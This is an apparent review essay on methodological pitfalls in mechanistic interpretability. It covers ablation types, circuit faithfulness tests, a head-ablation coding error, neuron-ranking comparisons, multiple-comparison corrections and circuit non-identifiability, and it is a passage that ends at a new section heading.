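Ablating a component with zeros deletes everything it carries. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that ablating it with an average, or with a value from another prompt, deletes only the information that varies between prompts.

Researchers have shown that two tests can disagree about the same edge in a tiny transformer. Its weights come from a compiler instead of from training, so they know its algorithm exactly. The model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of x's so far. One edge carries only the position of each letter from the input to an attention head. The third letter is in third position in every string, so replacing the edge's value with the one from another string changes nothing, and the edge appears unnecessary. Setting the value to zero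 removes the position information that the head needs, so the edge appears essential.

Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, had included this edge in the circuit they treated as correct for the model. They then tested three automated methods that replace activations with values from other prompts, or estimate the effect of doing so, and none recovered the circuit completely. Miller and colleagues removed from that circuit the edges that matter only when activations are replaced with zeros, and made all three methods score edges directly. All three then recovered the revised circuit perfectly, so the earlier failures were partly due to a mismatch between two definitions of importance.

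The right circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, for indirect object identification (IOI), Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if it should cover only the choice of name.

Replacing activations with averages can also give different results from replacing them with values from another prompt, because the other prompt may contain misleading information. In one task that Miller and colleagues examined, a model has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all activations with averages left an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the new activations also supplied evidence for a wrong answer.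 A component that carries information about the sport can therefore look more important with the second kind of replacement.

### Nodes, edges and the direction of patching

A researcher can replace a component's output for the whole model, which changes a node, or only for one later component that receives it, which changes an edge. If a head helps one later component and hinders another, its node score can be close to zero while two of its edges have large scores with opposite signs.

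Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then applied several procedures to the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, without changing the circuit itself. Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes outside the circuit with averages, at specific token positions, and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that the choice of procedure had a large effect on this percentage:

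- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher percentages. At specific token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Using values from other prompts instead of averages gave lower percentages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position, not just the ones that the circuit specifies, also gave lower percentages.
- Computing the averages from more prompts gave higher percentages.

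Some combinations gave results below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Results above 100% are possible because some of the ablated parts may normally suppress the right answer.

This experiment tested one fixed circuit, so it doesn't directly show how much a ranking would change. It is still relevant to rankings because automated searches keep or discard edges according to similar scores. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges with another procedure.

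They also distinguish four ways to test a circuit, depending on the prompt and on whether the researcher changes the circuit or everything outside it. These tests can give different results even in the two-component model min(1, a + b). The table compares a circuit containing only a with one containing both components.

| Prompt | Change | The circuit passes if | Only a | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
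| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The output falls to 0 | Fails | Passes |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The output rises to 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | The output stays at 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The output stays at 0 | Fails | Passes |

A researcher who uses only the second and third tests would accept component a alone as a complete circuit. In a real model, these two tests can give different results. When a researcher restores the circuit's components in a corrupted run, their clean signals can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit in a clean run blocks those routes.

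### The output measure

The output measure can make a component look unimportant even when the ablation has a clear effect inside the model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on two tasks. In the copying task, the model is given four random words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. In the other task, it must add two numbers from 1 to 20.

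GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the sums. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so no ablation can make the model look worse at sums. Unless removing a head happens to produce some right answers, all 144 heads tie at zero.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure near its maximum. Huang found an average log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, in units called nats) of −0.83 for copying, or a probability of about 44%. Ablating a head could lower that to 30% without changing the accuracy, as long as the right answer remained the most likely word. For sums, the average was −7.44, or about one chance in 1,700. Log-probability can still fall from there, so it can rank heads even on a task that the model always fails. It is doubtful that such a ranking reveals much about arithmetic, since the model can't do these sums.

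Yu and colleagues used a similarly coarse measure. They zeroed 100 highly ranked neurons in a fine-tuned model and counted how often its answer stayed the same. In Pythia-410m, about 99.8% of answers stayed the same on each of three tasks, and the figure was nearly the same when they zeroed random neurons. They conclude that much of the model's knowledge lies outside the highly ranked neurons. They would also have missed any change in probability too small to alter the answer.

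Measuring effects by probability can make components look redundant. Suppose that six neurons each add 2 to the logit difference between two possible words, for a total of 12. Removing one neuron lowers the probability of the favoured word by less than 0.01 percentage points, while removing all six lowers it from almost 100% to 50%. Each neuron therefore seems dispensable when measured by probability, even though it contributes one sixth of the logit difference. This could explain part of the redundant voting after "an", since words that start with a vowel presumably have nearly all the probability there.

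### An ablation that removed the wrong thing

Huang's main finding came from auditing existing code for ablating attention heads. Because of a programming error, the code didn't ablate individual heads at all.

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection. It then adds the result, another list of 768 numbers, to the residual stream. Each number in this second list is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers in the first, so every head can contribute to it.

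To remove head 3, a program has to zero its 64 numbers before the projection. The faulty code zeroed the corresponding 64 numbers after the projection, which removed part of every head's contribution and left most of head 3's in place. The mistake is easy to make because many programs intercept the output of the whole attention block, after the projection has mixed the heads.

Huang compared the two versions on 100 copying prompts, scoring each head by the drop in log-probability. The scores were almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.110 and a Pearson correlation of 0.057. The two top-five lists had no head in common, but two random top-five lists from 144 heads share nothing about 84% of the time, so this alone is weak evidence. The correlations are more informative, and unrelated rankings of 144 heads often produce values this close to zero.

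Sampling noise can't explain the disagreement. When Huang ran the correct version on another 100 prompts, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.974 with the first. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the faulty code's ranking was also nearly unrelated to the correct one, with a Pearson correlation of 0.001.

The correct version's top five heads were three in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. Huang then tested them on the 100 prompts not used to select them, with two controls. For the first, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. For the second, Huang drew another 1,000 sets, replacing each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer.

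| Heads | Average drop per head, in nats | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Selected top five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

A drop of 0.412 nats means the probability of the right word falls by about a third. None of the 1,000 random sets had an effect that large. The comparison with heads from the same layers matters because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where ablations might be more damaging in general.

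These controls show that the effect is real, but not that the heads specialise in copying. Ablating the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums, by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139 nats, which 7.8% of random sets would match or exceed. With 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the percentage rose to 27.4%. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did affect copying much more than sums. Huang set the ablated heads' outputs to zero throughout, so some of the damage could come from activations the model never encountered in training.

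Ablating with zeros and ablating with averages give different rankings, but both measure the effect of removing something from a particular head. The faulty code changes the ranking because it removes 64 numbers that don't belong to any particular head.

Swapping heads 3 and 7 in a layer changes only their numbers, so a correct program also swaps the scores listed under 3 and 7. The faulty program's list doesn't change, because the output of the attention block stays the same. It therefore assigns head 3's old score to the head that used to be number 7.

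Huang's code includes simpler tests of the same kind. They check on a small model that the ablation zeroes the requested head's numbers before the projection, leaves all the others unchanged, and has no effect after it is switched off. Such tests can't settle a disagreement between zero ablation and mean ablation, since both would pass.

### Rankings of neurons

Researchers who look for neurons that represent a property such as tense or gender have compared their methods in more detail. In much of the early work, they ranked the 768 entries of a word's vector, which they also called neurons, instead of the units inside MLP blocks.

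Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings of these entries in a multilingual version of BERT:

- Linear trains a linear probe to predict the property and ranks entries by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian models the entries with a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly adds whichever entry improves the prediction most.
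- Probeless trains nothing. It ranks entries by how much their average value differs between, say, past and present tense.

In all 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer that the study covered, the three top-100 lists shared more entries than the 1.7 expected by chance. But the best ranking depended on the test. Gaussian was best for predicting the property from a few entries, and even the linear probe was more accurate with Gaussian's entries than with its own. Probeless was usually the most effective for changing the model's behaviour.

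How the entries were changed mattered more than which ranking was used. For Spanish gender, the model made errors on only 1% of words after the 50 entries in layer 2 that Probeless ranked highest were set to zero. Shifting the same entries towards the other gender raised this to 49%, and on 37% of words the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Someone who only zeroed the entries would have concluded that they hardly matter.

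The success of Probeless should be interpreted with some caution, because the test shifts entries in proportion to the difference between the two averages, which Probeless also uses to rank them. Its top entries therefore move furthest, and the highest-ranked entry moves by eight times the difference. In the nine settings for which Antverg and Belinkov give detailed results in the main text, Probeless changed the intended property most often in five and Linear in four. Probeless never needed more entries than Linear and usually needed fewer.

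Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, extended the comparison to six methods and three models. They had no list of correct neurons to test against, so they treated agreement between methods as a sign of quality. For parts of speech in BERT, they report these overlaps among the top 10 to 50 entries:

| Pair of methods | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless and a linear probe with a mixed penalty | up to 66% |
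| Linear probes with a mixed and an L1 penalty | up to 64% |
| Probeless and a linear probe with an L1 penalty | up to 55% |
| A linear probe with an L2 penalty and any other method | at most 29% |
| Gaussian and any other method | little |
| Random selection and any method | under 3% |

Only the best-matched pairs of ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, though Fan and colleagues' summary gives that figure for ranking methods in general. Even Probeless, which agreed most with the other methods, had an average Jaccard index of only 0.27, equivalent to sharing about 42% of top neurons.

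The low overlap for the L2 penalty shows how a small technical choice can change a ranking. Both penalties discourage large weights, but L1 adds up their absolute values and L2 adds up their squares. If two entries carry the same signal and their weights must add up to 1, the L1 penalty is 1 however the probe divides the weight. The L2 penalty is 1 if one entry has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally. With L2, each entry therefore gets half the weight, and a less useful entry with no duplicate can rank above them. Components a and c changed places in the same way between restoring and ablation.

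Agreement is also a questionable measure of quality, because similar methods can outscore a different one just by agreeing with each other. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Three of the six methods they compare train the same kind of linear probe and differ only in the penalty, so a better method that found other neurons would get a low score.

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores for MLP neurons by how useful they were for finding groups of neurons that partly explain predictions. They used each score to select the top five neurons in each of 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, for each of about a million prompts. An algorithm then looked for groups of neurons that were often selected together. The researchers counted how many other prompts had a prediction that one of these groups could partly explain, meaning that zeroing the group changed the prediction and keeping the group largely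 preserved it.

| Score for a neuron | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient for the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
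| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Neurons from the best groups, shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

Changing the output measure made little difference here, but leaving out the gradient made a large one. That makes sense, because a neuron can be very active without affecting the prediction. The shuffled groups did better than all three scores that leave out the gradient, but they are new combinations of the neurons that activation times gradient had selected, not a random selection from the model.

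The winning score, activation times gradient, also has an advantage in this test because it linearly estimates the effect of setting a neuron's activation to zero, and Shilov and colleagues checked the groups by zeroing neurons. A test that replaced activations with averages or with values from other prompts might favour a different score. The percentages also don't show how many neurons the scores have in common, since two quite different selections could explain the same share of prompts.

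### Cases where methods agree

Quite different methods sometimes find the same components. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers. They trained a search for directions in the model's vector space that control the answer, then picked the neurons whose output weights point in those directions. Shilov and colleagues later ranked the layer's 14,336 neurons by activation times gradient and looked for those 28 among the top 40.

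| Type of question | Known neurons in the top 40 | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 17 of 28 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 20 of 26 | 76.9% |
| Months | 13 of 16 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 | 93.3% |

A random selection of 40 neurons would contain on average less than a tenth of one known neuron, so the two lists agree strongly. The Jaccard index makes this agreement look weaker. It is only 0.33, but it couldn't exceed 0.70 because one list has 40 neurons and the other has 28. The methods may agree so well because a few neurons in this layer account for much of the effect, so the choice of score has less influence on which neurons rank highest.

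Attribution patching can also give similar results with gradients from either the clean or the corrupted run. The two versions could disagree completely, as in the model min(1, a + b), where the score of a is 0 with the clean gradient and 1 with the corrupted gradient. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used both versions on models that process images and text, to find attention heads that drive internal signals for spatial relations such as "on top of". They describe the top heads from the two versions as largely consistent. If so, saturation can't have been a major problem for those heads.

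Similar results from using two rankings are weaker evidence that the rankings agree. Zeng and colleagues try to make chat models follow a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them. In selected heads, they strengthen the influence of the developer's text and weaken that of the user's text. Selecting the heads by direct logit attribution worked at least as well as selecting them by a gradient-based score. But in Llama-3.1-8B, changing every head worked just as well for obedience, with 81 to 86% of responses following the developer, compared with 79 to 86% for the selected heads. The main difference was that changing every head made responses degenerate into repetition 14 times as often, though still in only 0.29% of cases. When obedience depends so little on which heads are changed, two rankings can perform equally well without having many heads in common.

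## How many of the components that a scan flags are false positives?

Every screen produces a top ten, even if no component matters, because some scores have to be the highest. Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model for images and text, has 1,152 attention heads in its language part. Suppose none of them affected a task, so that their average scores were pure sampling noise. Researchers usually judge such scores by a p-value, the probability that noise alone would put an average at least this far from zero. If they flag every head with a p-value below 0.05, they will flag about

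1,152 × 0.05 ≈ 58

heads, all of them false positives. The highest score will typically lie about 3.3 standard errors above zero, and the tenth highest about 2.4. Since 1.96 is enough for significance in a single test, every head in the top ten would look convincing by itself.

Scanning neurons produces even more false positives. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 MLP neurons, so if every score were pure noise, a 5% significance threshold would flag about 17,400 of them, and the highest score would be about 4.6 standard errors above zero. Cut-offs based on the spread of the scores also produce false positives. Zhang and Nanda's rule of keeping heads more than two standard deviations from the mean would keep about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads if the scores were normally distributed noise.

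In most real screens some components do matter, and the share of false positives depends on how many:

false share ≈ 0.05 · m₀ / (0.05 · m₀ + w · m₁)

Here m₀ is the number of components without an effect, m₁ the number with one, and w the chance that the test detects a real effect. If 50 of the 1,152 heads have an effect and w is 80%, the researcher flags 40 real heads and 55 false ones, so 58% of the list is wrong. Using more prompts raises w but doesn't reduce the 55 false positives, so even with perfect detection 52% of the list would be wrong. If 1,000 of 348,160 neurons have an effect and w is 80%, 96% of the list is wrong.

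### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, m. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole screen at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but can flag slightly more components. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

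The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the flagged components. It compares the i-th smallest of the m p-values with 0.05 · i/m, finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that component and every component with a smaller p-value.

Suppose a researcher tests ten heads and gets the p-values 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.04, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The last four miss every threshold. The others compare as follows:

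| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, the researcher flags six heads. Benjamini–Hochberg flags three, and Bonferroni and Holm each flag one. If the fifth p-value were 0.024, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag five heads, including the one whose p-value of 0.021 is above its own threshold.

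The choice of correction depends on how the researcher will use the list of flagged components. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg and describes it as common in exploratory work because it is much less conservative than Bonferroni. A researcher who will retest every flagged head can tolerate a list in which 5% of the heads are false positives on average. A researcher who publishes a single head as the cause of a behaviour has more reason to use Bonferroni or Holm.

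The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for 1,152 heads from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.1. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, a head needs a little over four times as many prompts to have an even chance of passing. For 348,160 neurons the threshold is about 5.3 standard errors, which requires only 1.7 times as many prompts as the threshold for heads, although there are 300 times as many tests. Strict correction is therefore practical for researchers who can easily generate more prompts.

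### Components that rise and fall together

Screens score all heads on the same prompts, so the tests aren't independent. The expected number of false positives is still 58, but the number in any one screen varies more than it would if they were. In the extreme case of ten heads that are exact copies of each other, a 5% test flags none of them 95% of the time and all ten the other 5%.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however the tests are related, but they become stricter than necessary. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. A version that holds under any dependence divides the thresholds for m tests by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.6 for 1,152 heads.

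A permutation test on the maximum score takes the dependence from the data instead. One version works like this:

1. Score every head on every prompt.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On tails, reverse the signs of all the heads' scores on that prompt.
3. Divide each head's new average by its standard error and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.

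Since the scores of all heads change sign together, heads with similar scores stay similar in the shuffled data. For 1,152 independent heads the threshold is near Bonferroni's 4.1, and it falls towards 1.96 as the heads' scores become more alike. The test assumes that a head without an effect is equally likely to raise or lower the output by a given amount. If prompts from one template give similar scores, the researcher should toss one coin per template, not per prompt.

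### Why the winners' scores are too high

Even a real effect usually looks larger than it is in the screen that found it. A measured score is the true effect plus noise, and heads with lucky noise are more likely to reach the top. If true effects are normally distributed around zero with variance τ², and the noise has variance s², then

expected true effect = measured score · τ² / (τ² + s²)

If the true effects and the noise have equal variance, a head that scores 0.4 has an expected true effect of 0.2. In many screens, a few heads have large effects and the rest have almost none, so the top scores shrink less than this formula predicts and scores near the cut-off shrink more.

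Measuring the selected heads again on held-out prompts removes the bias, because the noise in the new measurements is independent of the selection. A researcher who selects 16 heads on one set of prompts and tests them on another also has to correct for only 16 tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 4.1 standard errors to about 3.0.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used separate sets of prompts to rank attention heads, choose how many to use, and test the result. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. They then copied activations from a run with one image and question into a run with another. The letter the model gave indicated what information the copied activations carried. They ranked all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of runs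 and chose the number of heads on another 100. For the final results, they used 500 new pairs, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

In 85.9% of cases, copying the outputs of the 16 selected heads made the model read the letter from the panel picked out in the other run. Copying the outputs of the random heads did so in at most 0.1% of cases. Selection inflated the scores only slightly, if at all. The eight heads that Gandikota and colleagues chose for their queries scored 83.5% on the pairs used to decide how many heads to select and 81.0% on the new pairs. The eight chosen for their keys scored 85.0% and 83.1%. With only 100 pairs in the earlier test, chance could also explain drops of this size.

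Success as a group doesn't prove that all 16 heads matter. The rule selected the first group size to reach 80% out of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Eight heads fell short, so at least one of the next eight must contribute, but the group result alone doesn't rule out that the other seven are false positives.

Huang matched the random heads to the flagged heads by layer, which controls for layers where ablating any head does damage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same control in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, for heads that attend from a question to the part of a long input that contains the answer. They hid a six-digit number in a video, either spoken or shown on screen, and ranked heads by their attention to it. Then they ablated the top 5% on held-out examples. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the share of spoken numbers that the model gave correctly fell from 98.3% to 0. When they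 instead ablated the same number of random heads in each layer, the share was 96.9%.

They also ablated smaller sets, 14 heads in this model and 10 in another, and tested the models on eight general benchmarks. Every score fell further than under random ablation, by 2.2 to 22.3 percentage points. After Holm's correction, only four of the eight drops were significant in each model. The other drops could be real but too small for the test to detect, since it used only three random sets per comparison.

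The number of random sets limits what such a control can show. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of neurons in image classifiers with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group with no special role would rank first out of 20 in 5% of cases, so no single group's result could remain significant after correction for many tests. Hod and colleagues therefore combined the ranks of all groups into one test per network and corrected the results with Benjamini–Hochberg. The groups were important more often than chance would predict, but not always more important than random groups on average.

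### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) whose signals predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this study and argues that interpretability research has the same weakness, as well as others that a correction can't fix.

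"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" tests a copy of BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about sentiment. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. These should disappear after a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons, and the paper expects them to.

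A correction doesn't help when the model with random weights can actually predict something. The paper trained linear probes on 1,000 sentences to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Random layers scramble the token vectors but preserve information about which words the sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment. Comparing the probe only with guessing therefore attributes to BERT's layers information that was already in their input.

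Two further tests gave partly positive results. In the test on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. The other test used Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

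*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also collects examples from earlier research. Heat maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier can look plausible even when its weights are random. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, find seemingly interpretable ones in random transformers, and circuit searches can return explanations for random networks.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and compute

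p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty networks are enough for a single test to reach a p-value of 0.048. Testing 1,152 heads separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 23,039 networks. If a researcher instead records only the highest head score in each network, the whole screen becomes a single test, and 20 networks are enough.

A fully random network is a weak baseline for patching scores because it can't do a task like IOI. The paper calls this kind of test a low bar and suggests other comparisons, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained model.

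### Testing a whole circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits, including those for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Three tests ask whether a circuit is ideal:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the full model on 40 to 60% of prompts, so neither is clearly better.
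- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score. If the two still vary together, some relevant information lies outside the circuit. A permutation test shuffles the pairing of the scores to see how strongly they would be related by chance.
- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis for each edge is that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time. To get irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed an edge from each. They used a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

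| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (compiled model) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's (compiled model) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (completing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data show a flaw. A small dataset makes passing easier, and so does the Bonferroni correction, because it makes it harder to call an edge unnecessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real flaws, so failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one.

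Two further tests compare a circuit with random ones and start from the assumption that it fails. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats a random circuit less than 90% of the time. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 to reject this at the 5% level. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models also did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits of equal size from the rest of the model. These circuits are therefore not products of chance, even though they fail most of the ideal tests.

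A circuit can pass a test against random circuits and still contain many edges that it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with those whose removal had mattered least. They could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Some of these edges may be false positives from the original search. Others may duplicate edges that remained, as a and b duplicate each other in the model min(1, a + b).

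### The hallucination neurons

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons both predicts and influences hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They asked the model each question ten times and kept the questions it always or never answered correctly. They then trained a linear probe that used all 348,160 neurons as inputs to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. An L1 penalty set nearly all the probe's weights to zero, and the researchers counted the neurons with nonzero weights, between two and ten depending on the run, as hallucination neurons.

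With so many candidates, some neurons will match the labels by luck. Over 1,000 answers, the best of 348,160 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of about 0.15 with the labels. Cavus and colleagues therefore tested the probes on held-out answers. They measured the probability that a probe rates a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. In Gemma, it was 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for general web questions. Luck in the selection can't explain the first two figures, so the prediction part of the claim holds up.

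It is less clear whether these particular neurons are special. In Gemma, Cavus and colleagues checked whether a selected neuron had a correlation above 0.7 with some unselected neuron, how much the selection changed over five bootstrap samples, and how many of the same neurons ranked highest with an L2 penalty.

| Questions | Neurons selected | Highly correlated with an unselected neuron | Jaccard, bootstrap | Also selected with L2 |
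|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| General web | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

An L1 penalty can keep any one of several similar neurons, so a slightly different dataset can change the list without making the probe worse. The correlations would be more informative alongside the same figure for random neurons, many of which may also correlate closely with at least one of 348,160 neurons.

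The selections are still far from random. The trivia and biomedical sets share four neurons, while random sets of this size would share about 0.0002 on average. Cavus and colleagues give a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Their null hypothesis is that every neuron is equally likely to be in a set. This may be too easy to reject, because the probe could select neurons that vary a lot on all kinds of questions, whatever the labels are. Training the probe on shuffled labels would show how often it selects the same neurons when the labels carry no information.

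The evidence that the neurons influence answers is weaker. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero or doubled them, and counted correct answers:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons from the same layers | Selected neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% | 46.7% |

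They conclude that the selected neurons have a significant effect beyond that of random ones. However, their p-values (below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma) come from comparing the model with the selected neurons zeroed to the unchanged model. In Gemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while zeroing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Since random sets can change accuracy this much, it is hard to attribute the 0.9-point drop to the selection.

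The direction of the effect is also odd for neurons that are supposed to promote hallucination. Zeroing them lowered accuracy, possibly because the model refused more questions, which counted as wrong answers. But doubling them also lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like mild general damage. Cavus and colleagues didn't test the models' other abilities, and they say that doing so is the most important follow-up.

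### Is any effect exactly zero?

Arguably, a trained network has almost no false positives in the strict sense, because almost every component changes the output a little. The hypothesis that a component's average effect is exactly zero is therefore almost always false, and any test will reject it with enough prompts. Suppose a head changes the logit difference by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. That average is half a standard error from zero with 100 prompts and five standard errors from zero with 10,000. Five is enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,152 heads, although 0.005 is only about 0.14% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI.

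The objection is right about that hypothesis, but testing is still useful if a researcher sets a minimum effect δ worth knowing about and flags a head only if its average exceeds δ by the required number of standard errors. If δ is 0.05, more prompts make it less likely that the head with an effect of 0.005 is flagged by chance. A head with a true effect of 0.08 and the same standard deviation typically lies three standard errors above δ with 100 prompts and six with 400. With more prompts, the list of flagged heads approaches the set of heads whose effects exceed δ. The tolerance of 40 to 60% in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test serves the same purpose as δ.

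Choosing the threshold δ takes judgement, and applying it to one head at a time can miss joint effects. If 100 heads each add 0.03 to the logit difference, none passes a δ of 0.05, but together they add 3.

The other useful null hypothesis is that a component matters no more than a random one from the same layer. More prompts can't make everything significant under this test, because only 5% of heads can be in the top 5%. But a layer of Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 heads, so the best head in a layer can't get a p-value below about 0.03. Comparing sets of heads allows much smaller p-values, since there are millions of ways to draw eight heads from one layer. Some set will still rank highest in a layer that contributes nothing to the task, so the top set should also have to exceed a minimum effect.

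## Can several different circuits explain the same behaviour equally well?

A statistician who fits the line y = (a + b)x can learn the sum a + b from data, but not a and b separately. If the sum is 3, then a = 1 and b = 2 fit exactly as well as a = 2 and b = 1, and more observations don't help to choose between them. Statisticians call a and b non-identifiable.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. Three of its four authors later ran the resampling experiments on GPT-2 and Llama. The paper defines an explanation as an algorithm together with the part of the network that carries it out. The explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if only one explanation meets a fixed set of criteria. Two explanations conflict if they cover the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but give different algorithms,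 or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Redundancy is enough to cause the problem, as in the model min(1, a + b), where either component alone gives the right output.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

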